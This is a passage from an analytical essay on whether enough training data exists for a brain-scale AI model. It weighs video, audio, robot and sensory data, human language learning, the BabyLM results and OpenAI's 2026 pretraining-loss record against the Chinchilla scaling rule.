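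Sound adds less. By the same estimate, there are 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds of public audio that does not duplicate a video or a transcript. At just under 100 tokens per second, that comes to 50 to 100 trillion tokens. Most of those tokens would describe voices, music and noise. Speech contains only about three tokens of words per second, so a transcript of all this audio would have at most 3 trillion tokens. Even if someone were talking throughout the 10 trillion seconds of video, transcripts would add only 30 trillion tokens, about 6 percent of the indexed web.

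Epoch AI estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens of all kinds of data will be available in 2030. The top of that range happens to equal the brain-scale requirement. To illustrate how the stock could be that large, Epoch AI starts with 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, doubles the total to allow for growth until 2030, and discards 80 percent as low quality. That leaves 2.4 quadrillion distinct tokens. A model then trains on these ten times, so most of the 20 quadrillion effective tokens are repeats.

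Developers have used very little of this stock so far. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) calculates that DINOv3, an image model from Meta, was trained on 3.9 trillion visual tokens, more than the three other image models it covers. Even that figure is inflated, because DINOv3 trains on ten overlapping crops of each picture, which together make 954 tokens. The smaller version of *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open Swiss model for text and images, had about 850 billion visual tokens in its largest training stage.

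### Whether images help with language

Visual data can make up for a shortage of text only if training on it improves a model's language as well as its handling of images and video. In 2024 there was little evidence that it does. Villalobos and colleagues cited a 2023 study of mixed-modal scaling laws by Aghajanyan and colleagues, which found some synergy between text and other kinds of data in an even mix. Epoch AI mentioned signs that the benefit of combining speech with text grows with scale, but concluded that there was too little research to be sure.

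Tong and colleagues have since tested this directly. They trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. Adding video without captions slightly improved predictions of ordinary web text. Adding images with captions made those predictions slightly worse, probably because captions are written differently from other web pages. Every model trained on visual data did somewhat worse than the text-only model on a separate collection of notes that was less like the training text.

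In a further comparison at 10^21 FLOP, the dense model trained on both kinds of data had a loss on web text about 0.02 lower than the text-only model. For sparse models, the loss was about 0.02 higher. Training on images and video therefore does little harm to language performance, which is useful for developers who want a model that can also process visual input. But there is no sign that 520 billion visual tokens improved language performance as much as 520 billion more text tokens would have.

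Wu and colleagues provide something closer to an exchange rate. They trained sparse models with up to 3 billion active parameters on 250 billion tokens of text, and added 10, 20 or 30 tokens of image data per 100 tokens of text. They then estimated how much compute each mixture needs to match the text loss of a text-only model:

| Image-data tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute in total | Reduction in compute spent on text |
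|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 9.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 | 16.9% | 10.1% |

At a fixed model size, the saving in text can be no larger than the saving in text compute. Image data equal to 30 percent of the text therefore replaced at most a tenth of the text, or one text token for every three image tokens. The gain also shrank quickly as images were added. For every 100 tokens of text, the first 10 tokens of image data saved 4.8 percent, the next 10 saved 3.7 percent, and the last 10 saved 1.6 percent. Some of the saving may have come from the captions and articles that accompanied the images. Three measurements are too few to establish a limit. But a brain-scale model trained on the indexed web would need other data to replace 97.5 percent of its text, and nothing in these results suggests that images could do that.

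Average loss may not reflect gains in particular skills. In the same study, scores on 16 text tests hardly changed overall, but models trained on images were better at finding their way through mazes and maps described only in words. The advantage grew with model size. For forecasts of an AI that must understand physical space, the exchange rate may understate the value of images.

Transfer to visual tasks is much stronger. Tong and colleagues trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures, and others on 20 billion such tokens plus 80 billion of ordinary text, video or captioned images. All the mixed models answered questions about pictures better than the model trained only on those questions. In another experiment, models learned to predict what a robot would see after moving. With 200 billion training tokens in total, raising the share of robot navigation data above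 1 percent improved performance little. General data can evidently replace a lot of specialised visual data. To help with a shortage of general text, visual data would need to replace text.

### Whether images change the ratio

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter comes from text, and the best ratio may be different for a model that also learns from images. Four studies estimate how the best number of tokens, D, should grow with the number of parameters, N. The last column below extends each trend from a billion parameters to 10^15, a millionfold increase. For sparse models, N counts only active parameters.

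| Study and kind of model | Data | Best D grows as | Change in tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues, dense | Text and images | N^0.90 | 4 times fewer |
| Shukor and colleagues, sparse | Text and images | N^1.80 | 60,000 times more |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Text | N^1.13 | 6 times more |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Images | N^1.70 | 16,000 times more |
| Wu and colleagues, sparse | Text | N^0.54 | 590 times fewer |
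| *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026), sparse | Text or images | N^1.0 | No change |

These trends come from models with at most a few billion active parameters, so the larger factors are not credible. Still, the trends show that the ratio for a brain-scale model with vision is even less certain than the ratio for text.

Part of the disagreement arises because the models do different tasks. The models of Shukor and colleagues take in images but produce only text. Those of Tong and colleagues also learn to generate images, and need far more visual data as they grow. On their trend, a dense model's need for images relative to text rises 51-fold between a billion and a trillion parameters, and would rise about 2,600-fold between a billion and 10^15. For sparse models, the increase to 10^15 would be only about 110-fold, mainly because they need more text. The low exponent found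 by Wu and colleagues may result from their reading the loss partway through longer runs, a practice that probably also misled Kaplan and colleagues in 2020.

Twenty tokens per parameter is still a reasonable guess for a model that only reads images. If the model must also generate images, adding video to the training set increases the amount of data it needs as well as the amount available, so the shortfall could grow.

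### Scientific data, cameras and robots

The largest existing datasets outside the web are scientific. Villalobos and colleagues cite a forecast that astronomy and genomics would produce several million terabytes of compressed data a year, and convert this to a stock of roughly 10^18 tokens, 50 times the brain-scale requirement. But nearly all of this data is repetition or noise. Epoch AI notes that at most 0.4 percent of the human genome varies from person to person, and estimates that genetic data without duplicates would come to tens of trillions of tokens. Nobody has shown that training on long DNA sequences improves a model's language.

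New video recordings could supply a very large number of tokens. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020. If all of them recorded continuously, they would produce 2 × 10^17 seconds of video a year, or more than 4 × 10^18 tokens at 22 tokens per second. Twenty-nine million cameras, 0.4 percent of that year's production, could record 2 × 10^16 tokens in a year. Much of the footage would show scenes in which little changes, such as empty corridors and parked cars.

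Robots could generate tokens even faster. Haddadin and colleagues calculated the storage and computing that a fleet of 120 would need. Each robot has seven cameras, a laser scanner, and sensors for touch and joint position. By the lower of their two token counts, each robot would produce about 460,000 tokens a second, and the fleet would produce 1.4 × 10^14 in 30 days. At that rate, 1,400 robots could produce enough tokens for a brain-scale training set in a year.

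Three-quarters of these tokens are readings from the arms, hands and skin, mostly taken 1,000 times a second, and consecutive readings are nearly identical. If each camera counted for 22 tokens per second and the other sensors were left out, the fleet would produce one three-thousandth as many tokens. The plan allows 800 hours of robot time to practise a single skill, such as opening a drawer, which would produce 1.3 trillion tokens. GPT-3 learned to write passable English from less than a quarter as many. Haddadin and colleagues themselves argue that the volume of robot data matters less than its quality, meaning accurate records of what the robot did and what happened as a result.

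Conversations with AI systems contain more language per token. If a billion people each typed 250 tokens a day to an AI system, they would write 9 × 10^13 tokens a year, about a fifth as many as the indexed web contains. At that rate, reaching 2 × 10^16 tokens would take about 220 years. These messages may still be unusually valuable, because users point out mistakes and report whether a suggestion worked. Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from such interactions, or from their own observations and experiments, to surpass human knowledge of the real world.

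### Paying people to write or talk

At ten dollars an hour, the 10 million paid typists considered earlier would cost 290 billion dollars a year, or a third of a cent per token. The full 2 × 10^16 tokens would cost 67 trillion dollars, more than half the annual output of the world economy. These figures assume that the typists work every day of the year and type without pausing to think. If careful writers worked at a quarter of the typists' speed, each token would cost four times as much.

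Paid writing makes more sense for small amounts of text that the web lacks, such as experts' explanations of how they solve problems in their field. At the same wage, people writing at typing speed would produce 3 × 10^11 tokens for a billion dollars, as many as GPT-3 trained on. Experts charge more and write more slowly, so a realistic budget would buy far less.

People talk faster than they type. Villalobos and colleagues put speech at 100 to 160 words a minute, and at that rate a brain-scale training set would require 1.7 to 2.7 trillion hours of talk. That is between 200 and 330 hours from every person alive, which most people probably speak in a year or so. A developer would need their permission to record it, and much of it would be about everyday matters such as meals.

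## What human learners and deployed models show

A person learns to talk, read and reason from something like a hundred million words, about a hundred-millionth of what the rule of 20 prescribes for 10^15 parameters. Language models with at most about a hundredth as many parameters as the brain has synapses can solve hard math problems. Both facts are reasons to doubt that human-level ability takes 10^15 parameters and 20 tokens for each. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if a developer built a Transformer of that size.

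### The words a person meets

Jill Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) made day-long recordings of young American children and counted about 12,300 words a day from adults near the average child. At that rate, a child hears 4.5 million words a year, or 81 million by age 18. Reading for an hour a day from age eight, at Cotra's four words a second, adds 53 million. The total is 1.3 × 10^8 words, or about 1.7 × 10^8 tokens.

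Talkative families, television and a lot of reading can raise this several times over, but to reach a billion words by the age of 20, a person would have to read for more than nine hours every day from birth.

An adult brain probably has a few hundred trillion synapses. If it has 2 × 10^14, the 1.7 × 10^8 tokens a person encounters amount to about one token for every 1.2 million synapses, compared with 20 tokens per synapse under the rule of 20. By the same rule, that many tokens would be the right amount for a model with 8.5 million parameters.

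The corrected Chinchilla formula gives an equally discouraging prediction. A model with unlimited parameters trained on 1.7 × 10^8 tokens would have a loss of 3.85, which means it would typically give the correct next token a probability of about 2 percent, compared with about 14 percent for Chinchilla itself.

But people are bad at guessing the next token. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that their human subjects did worse than one of the smallest versions of GPT-3. The scaling law predicts loss, and people's loss is high, so human learners are not a counterexample to it. People do learn other skills from little text, such as following an argument, noticing when it goes wrong, and picking up a new card game from one explanation.

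### Counting the senses instead

People also see, hear and touch, and these senses carry far more information than words do. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Kristin Koch and colleagues measured signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human retina sends the brain about 10^7 bits a second. At that rate, it would send about 10^16 bits over thirty years (9.5 × 10^8 seconds), compared with the 2 × 10^16 tokens required for a brain-scale model.

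The brain only appears to follow the rule of 20, because the comparison matches bits with tokens. A token from a typical vocabulary takes 16 bits to write down. Converting bits to tokens at that rate and leaving out eight hours of sleep a night lowers the total to 3.9 × 10^14 tokens, or 0.4 per synapse for a brain with 10^15 synapses.

Other ways of counting give very different answers. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that the senses gather about 10^9 bits a second, while people act on information at only about 10 bits a second, whether typing, playing a video game or solving a puzzle. The table applies these rates, and two of the video rates used earlier, to 30 years of waking life.

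| What is counted | Rate | Total in tokens | Tokens per synapse, at 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information people act on | 10 bits/s | 4 × 10^8 | 0.0000004 |
| Sight, at Epoch AI's central video rate | 22 tokens/s | 1.4 × 10^10 | 0.00001 |
| Sight, at the lower robot-camera rate | 15,000 tokens/s | 9.5 × 10^12 | 0.01 |
| Signals in the optic nerve | 10^7 bits/s | 3.9 × 10^14 | 0.4 |
| Signals at all the sense organs | 10^9 bits/s | 3.9 × 10^16 | 39 |

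The same 30 years contain between 4 × 10^8 and 4 × 10^16 tokens, depending on the row, so the brain can appear to follow the rule or to break it by a factor of 50 million.

Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has used a count of this kind to argue that a four-year-old has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model gets from text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, which at 10^7 bits a second comes to 5.8 × 10^14 bits. That is about equal to the 6.4 × 10^14 bits in Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens.

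Each token in the scaling law is one prediction that the training algorithm scores and uses to update the model. Most predictions in filtered text are about something new, while most of what reaches the eye repeats what was there a moment earlier. A fair conversion of sensory input into tokens would count only information that the learner could not have predicted and could use, and nobody knows how to measure that for a child.

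### Blind and deaf learners

If the volume of sensory data explained why people need so little text, losing most of it should do great harm. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, each auditory nerve has about 30,000, and the skin has perhaps 230,000 for touch. A person born blind therefore goes without input from more than four-fifths of these fibres.

Blind children learn to speak fluently, and blind adults work as lawyers, programmers and mathematicians. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2019) asked people blind from birth to compare the meanings of verbs such as "peek", "stare", "glow" and "sparkle", and their judgements closely resembled those of sighted people. The blind participants had learned the differences from language. Colour is a partial exception, since blind and sighted people agree less about the colours of animals.

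Deafness, by contrast, removes only about 60,000 fibres, some 3 percent of the total. Yet a deaf child who isn't exposed to sign language until late childhood often has lasting difficulty with grammar. Deaf children of signing parents learn to sign on about the same timetable as hearing children learn to speak. The tiny share of the raw bits that contains language evidently matters much more than the rest.

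This evidence is limited, because the corrected Chinchilla formula is a power law in which an eightfold cut in data only about doubles the data penalty. Touch and movement may also teach a blind child what sight teaches other children, and the brain may well get more than enough of both, in which case the number of bits isn't what matters.

### An oversized brain

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said in a 2014 online discussion that the brain has about 10^14 synapses and people live for only about 10^9 seconds, so they have far more parameters than data. He concluded that people must learn mostly from raw perception. But people may really have far more parameters than data. Gaining experience takes an animal years and can kill it, while extra synapses only use some energy, so a brain much too large for its data might be the right design.

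Measurements of memory fit this reading. Thomas Landauer estimated in 1986, from how fast people take in and forget material in experiments, that an adult remembers about 10^9 bits. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) found that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with 500 million parameters would have room for everything Landauer counted. (He counted what people could recall or recognise in tests. Skills such as walking, or recognising a face from an odd angle, may take up much more.)

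Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half the brain in young children with severe epilepsy, and many of these children later speak well. This suggests the brain has spare capacity, although even half a brain is very large relative to 1.7 × 10^8 tokens.

Size alone doesn't explain how the brain learns so well. In the Chinchilla formula, adding parameters doesn't reduce the data penalty. The experiments with strong regularisation and ensembles did better, making a fixed amount of text as useful as roughly 5 to 13 times as much. The brain may benefit from something similar, because synapses that release their chemicals at random act a little like dropout, a regularisation method that switches off random parts of a network during training. But even a 13-fold gain is far too small to close a hundred-million-fold shortfall.

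### Evolution as pretraining

A newborn's brain may already be trained. Foals walk within hours of birth, and human babies prefer faces to other patterns almost immediately, so animals inherit some of what they know.

The genome is too small to hold the rest. It has less than one bit for every ten thousand synapses, and geneticists think that most of it has no function that depends on its exact sequence. Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, and most of these differences probably have no effect, so the genetic differences behind the two species' unequal talent for language contain little information.

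Skills that evolution had no time to prepare for are a better test. Writing is about 5,000 years old, and computer programming is less than a century old. People learn both from an amount of text that would be too small to teach a language model starting from scratch. They must have inherited a good general way of learning, perhaps along with some rough expectations about objects, people and speech.

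Evolution then looks more like choosing a network's design and training recipe than like a first pass through the data. The animals that failed along the way do not count towards D, just as a laboratory's discarded experiments do not. A better recipe might therefore someday give a machine some of the same advantage.

### Making one's own data

Children gather some of their own data. They drop spoons to see what happens, and they ask why and get an answer aimed at what they failed to understand. Richard Held and Alan Hein showed in 1963 how much this can matter. They put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same scenes. The walking kitten learned to judge depth normally, but the one in the basket at first did not.

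The brain also replays experience. When a rat sleeps, brain cells that fired in a certain order as it ran along a track fire again in that order, up to about 20 times faster. If people replayed words at that speed for eight hours a night, they could go through each day's language ten times.

Repetition on that scale can't close a gap this large. Even at the ceiling in Muennighoff and colleagues' law, 16.4 times the original text, 1.7 × 10^8 tokens would count as only 2.8 × 10^9. Choosing what to learn next is more promising, because the answer to a well-chosen question may teach as much as thousands of random sentences. The benefit is hard to quantify, though, and language models rarely choose what to learn during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn to predict text.

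### What BabyLM found

The remaining possibility is that the scaling laws describe one kind of network, trained in one way, and do not apply to brains. The BabyLM challenge comes close to testing this. Since 2023 its organisers have invited researchers to train the best language model they can on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. A harder division allows only 10 million. The supplied text includes transcribed speech to children, film subtitles and children's books.

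One of the contest's tests, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence in pairs that differ in a single grammatical detail. In the first year, the best entries used a modified Transformer with about one parameter per word of training text. On average across the contest's tests, they outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Learning English grammar, at least as these tests measure it, therefore doesn't require a brain or a web-sized dataset.

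Knowledge of the world has been harder for the models to learn. The 2024 contest added a two-choice test of basic facts about objects, space and people, and most entries did little better than guessing. None of the winners can converse like a twelve-year-old.

The best models of 2023 made hundreds of passes through their training text. In 2024 the organisers found that scores rose strongly with the compute an entry had used, although everyone had the same number of words. They capped the number of passes at ten in 2025. Attempts to imitate childhood more directly mostly failed. Presenting simple sentences before difficult ones rarely helped, and in 2024 no entry in the division for text with images beat the organisers' baseline.

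So an ordinary Transformer can learn one part of human language from a human amount of text if the developer uses enough compute, but nobody has trained one to learn the rest from that much text. This makes the last explanation the most convincing. It removes the grounds for expecting a brain to need 20 tokens per synapse, but it doesn't show that a Transformer with 10^15 parameters would need fewer than 20 tokens per parameter.

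Brain-based forecasts take the model's size from the brain but its data requirement from Transformers, and the resulting training compute is far more than a brain uses. By Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in 30 years. Training the dense brain-scale model under the rule of 20 would take 1.2 × 10^32 FLOP, about a hundred million times as much. If a brain really is equivalent to 10^15 parameters, it learns in some way that the rule doesn't describe.

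### What a trillion parameters can do

The largest open-weight models of 2026 have around 10^12 parameters, according to their developers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 × 10^12, which is 60 to 600 times fewer than the usual estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain. Its training took about 10^25 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's estimate for 30 years of brain activity.

Models of this size and smaller write working software and use other programs to complete long tasks. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, which has 685 billion parameters. It solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the median score is usually close to zero.

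OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but they can't include a dense model at brain scale. A training run of 10^27 FLOP, which would have taken two-fifths of the company's chips, could train a dense model with 10^15 parameters on only 1.7 × 10^11 tokens, about half the number used to train GPT-3. Storing the parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of about 5,000 current chips. Yet one of OpenAI's models has begun producing mathematics that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, considers groundbreaking.

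Mathematics and programming therefore don't require 10^15 parameters. Other human abilities might, such as learning a job over several months, which a finished model cannot do because its parameters stay fixed. The models also needed about 200,000 times as much text as a person encounters to reach this level. They may use more data to make up for their small size, while brains use their larger size to make up for having less data. If so, a much larger network might need less text for the same ability, but no experiment has come near the scale needed to test this.

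### OpenAI's record of loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22, contains the best public evidence on how quickly such models are improving at prediction. It reports the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Code is more predictable than prose, so the losses are well below those of around 2 in the Chinchilla experiments. Pachocki argues that laboratories should share their pretraining losses as a basis for safety standards.

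overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing the mathematical results. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 forecast, and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

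The sevenfold figure depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). If the newer tokenizer packs more code into each token, each token is harder to predict, and the loss per token could stay level while the model improved. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small.

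### Loss and ability come apart

Techkoll reports that two broader measures of ability, Epoch AI's capability index and METR's own, kept rising in early 2026 but had no matching jump. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long chains of written reasoning. This skill raises test scores but barely changes the loss, and OpenAI's models have improved at it and at prediction at different times.

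The clearest example is GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Much of the difference came from the reinforcement learning that OpenAI applied to o3 after pretraining.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same point using his company's data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve on December 4 and stressed that loss does not depend on this second stage of training. So a model's ability can improve substantially without any change in its parameter count or the amount of text it was trained on. A forecast that converts an ability into a parameter count and then into tokens omits this improvement.

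### What might explain the acceleration

More compute alone is unlikely to explain OpenAI's new rate of decline, which is 0.156 a year from a level of about 0.9, or 17 percent a year. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding start-up Magic, gives losses for one training recipe at four compute budgets. Raising compute a hundredfold, from 10^21 to 10^23 FLOP, lowered the loss on private code by 18 percent, and the next tenfold increase lowered it by only 4 percent more. If OpenAI's models resembled Magic's, OpenAI would have needed at least a hundred times more compute each year.

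gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic account on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and then made several quick increases in scale with chips it already had.

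This is numerically possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given ability several-fold each year. If that factor is three and affordable compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute would grow by a factor of 3^2 × 4^2, or 144, during a two-year delay. On Magic's curve, that is enough for about a year of progress at the new rate. Over the roughly three and a half years from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by roughly 0.04 a year, only twice the rate before the break.

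Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear, perhaps because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies use different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable.

A change in the training mix could also have contributed. OpenAI measures loss on code, and adding more code to the training set lowers that loss faster than the loss on ordinary prose. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the proportion of code as an unglamorous choice that may still yield gains. AI systems may also have started to speed up the research itself. Pachocki thinks that AI could bring many rapid advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but a catch-up explains most of the 2026 data without any such speedup.

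### What this does to a fixed ratio

A better recipe changes the constants in the scaling law, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes with them. Suppose an improvement makes each parameter count as m of the old ones and each token as k. The formula becomes

L = E + A/(mN)^α + B/(kD)^β

With the two exponents about equal, the old rule of 20 now applies to the effective quantities, so kD = 20 × mN, and the best ratio is

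D/N = 20 × m/k

The saving in compute is m × k. Improvements that get more out of each token lower the number of tokens a model needs, and improvements that get more out of each parameter raise it.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better datasets reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. With these factors, if the datasets improved only k and the designs only m, the best ratio would fall to 20 × 3.7/12, or about 6 tokens per parameter, and a dense brain-scale model would need 6 × 10^15 tokens.

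That split is a guess, however. A better optimizer is part of the design, but it may well extract more from each token. If all 44-fold of the combined gain went into k, the ratio would be 0.45, and the indexed web would be just large enough for 10^15 parameters. If it all went into m, the ratio would be almost 900. The same saving in compute is compatible with both. OpenAI's record can't decide between them either, since it gives losses and dates without parameters, tokens or FLOP. (Raschka asks for the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis.)

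There are further reasons not to rely on the figure of 6. Its baseline is a dataset from 2019, while DeepMind derived its rule from better text. Patel and Han also doubt that their result applies to large models, which have spare capacity and may do best with a bigger, messier dataset. A developer who filtered heavily would also have to train on the remaining text dozens of times.

With its own training recipe, the company Magic matched the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model using about 50 times less compute. Across three kinds of test text, the reduction ranged from 45-fold on research papers to 127-fold on mathematics. If Magic had kept DeepSeek's ratio of tokens to active parameters, a 50-fold reduction in compute would mean training on about 7 times fewer tokens, or just under 5 trillion. If it had instead kept DeepSeek's number of active parameters, it would have used 50 times fewer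 tokens, or 660 billion.

In practice, developers overtrain models, using far more tokens per parameter than the Chinchilla level. Patel and Han estimate that the most advanced models use up to 100 times that level, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, partly because smaller models also save compute during reinforcement learning. At that ratio, the effective stock of 4 × 10^14 tokens would be enough for only 2 × 10^11 parameters.
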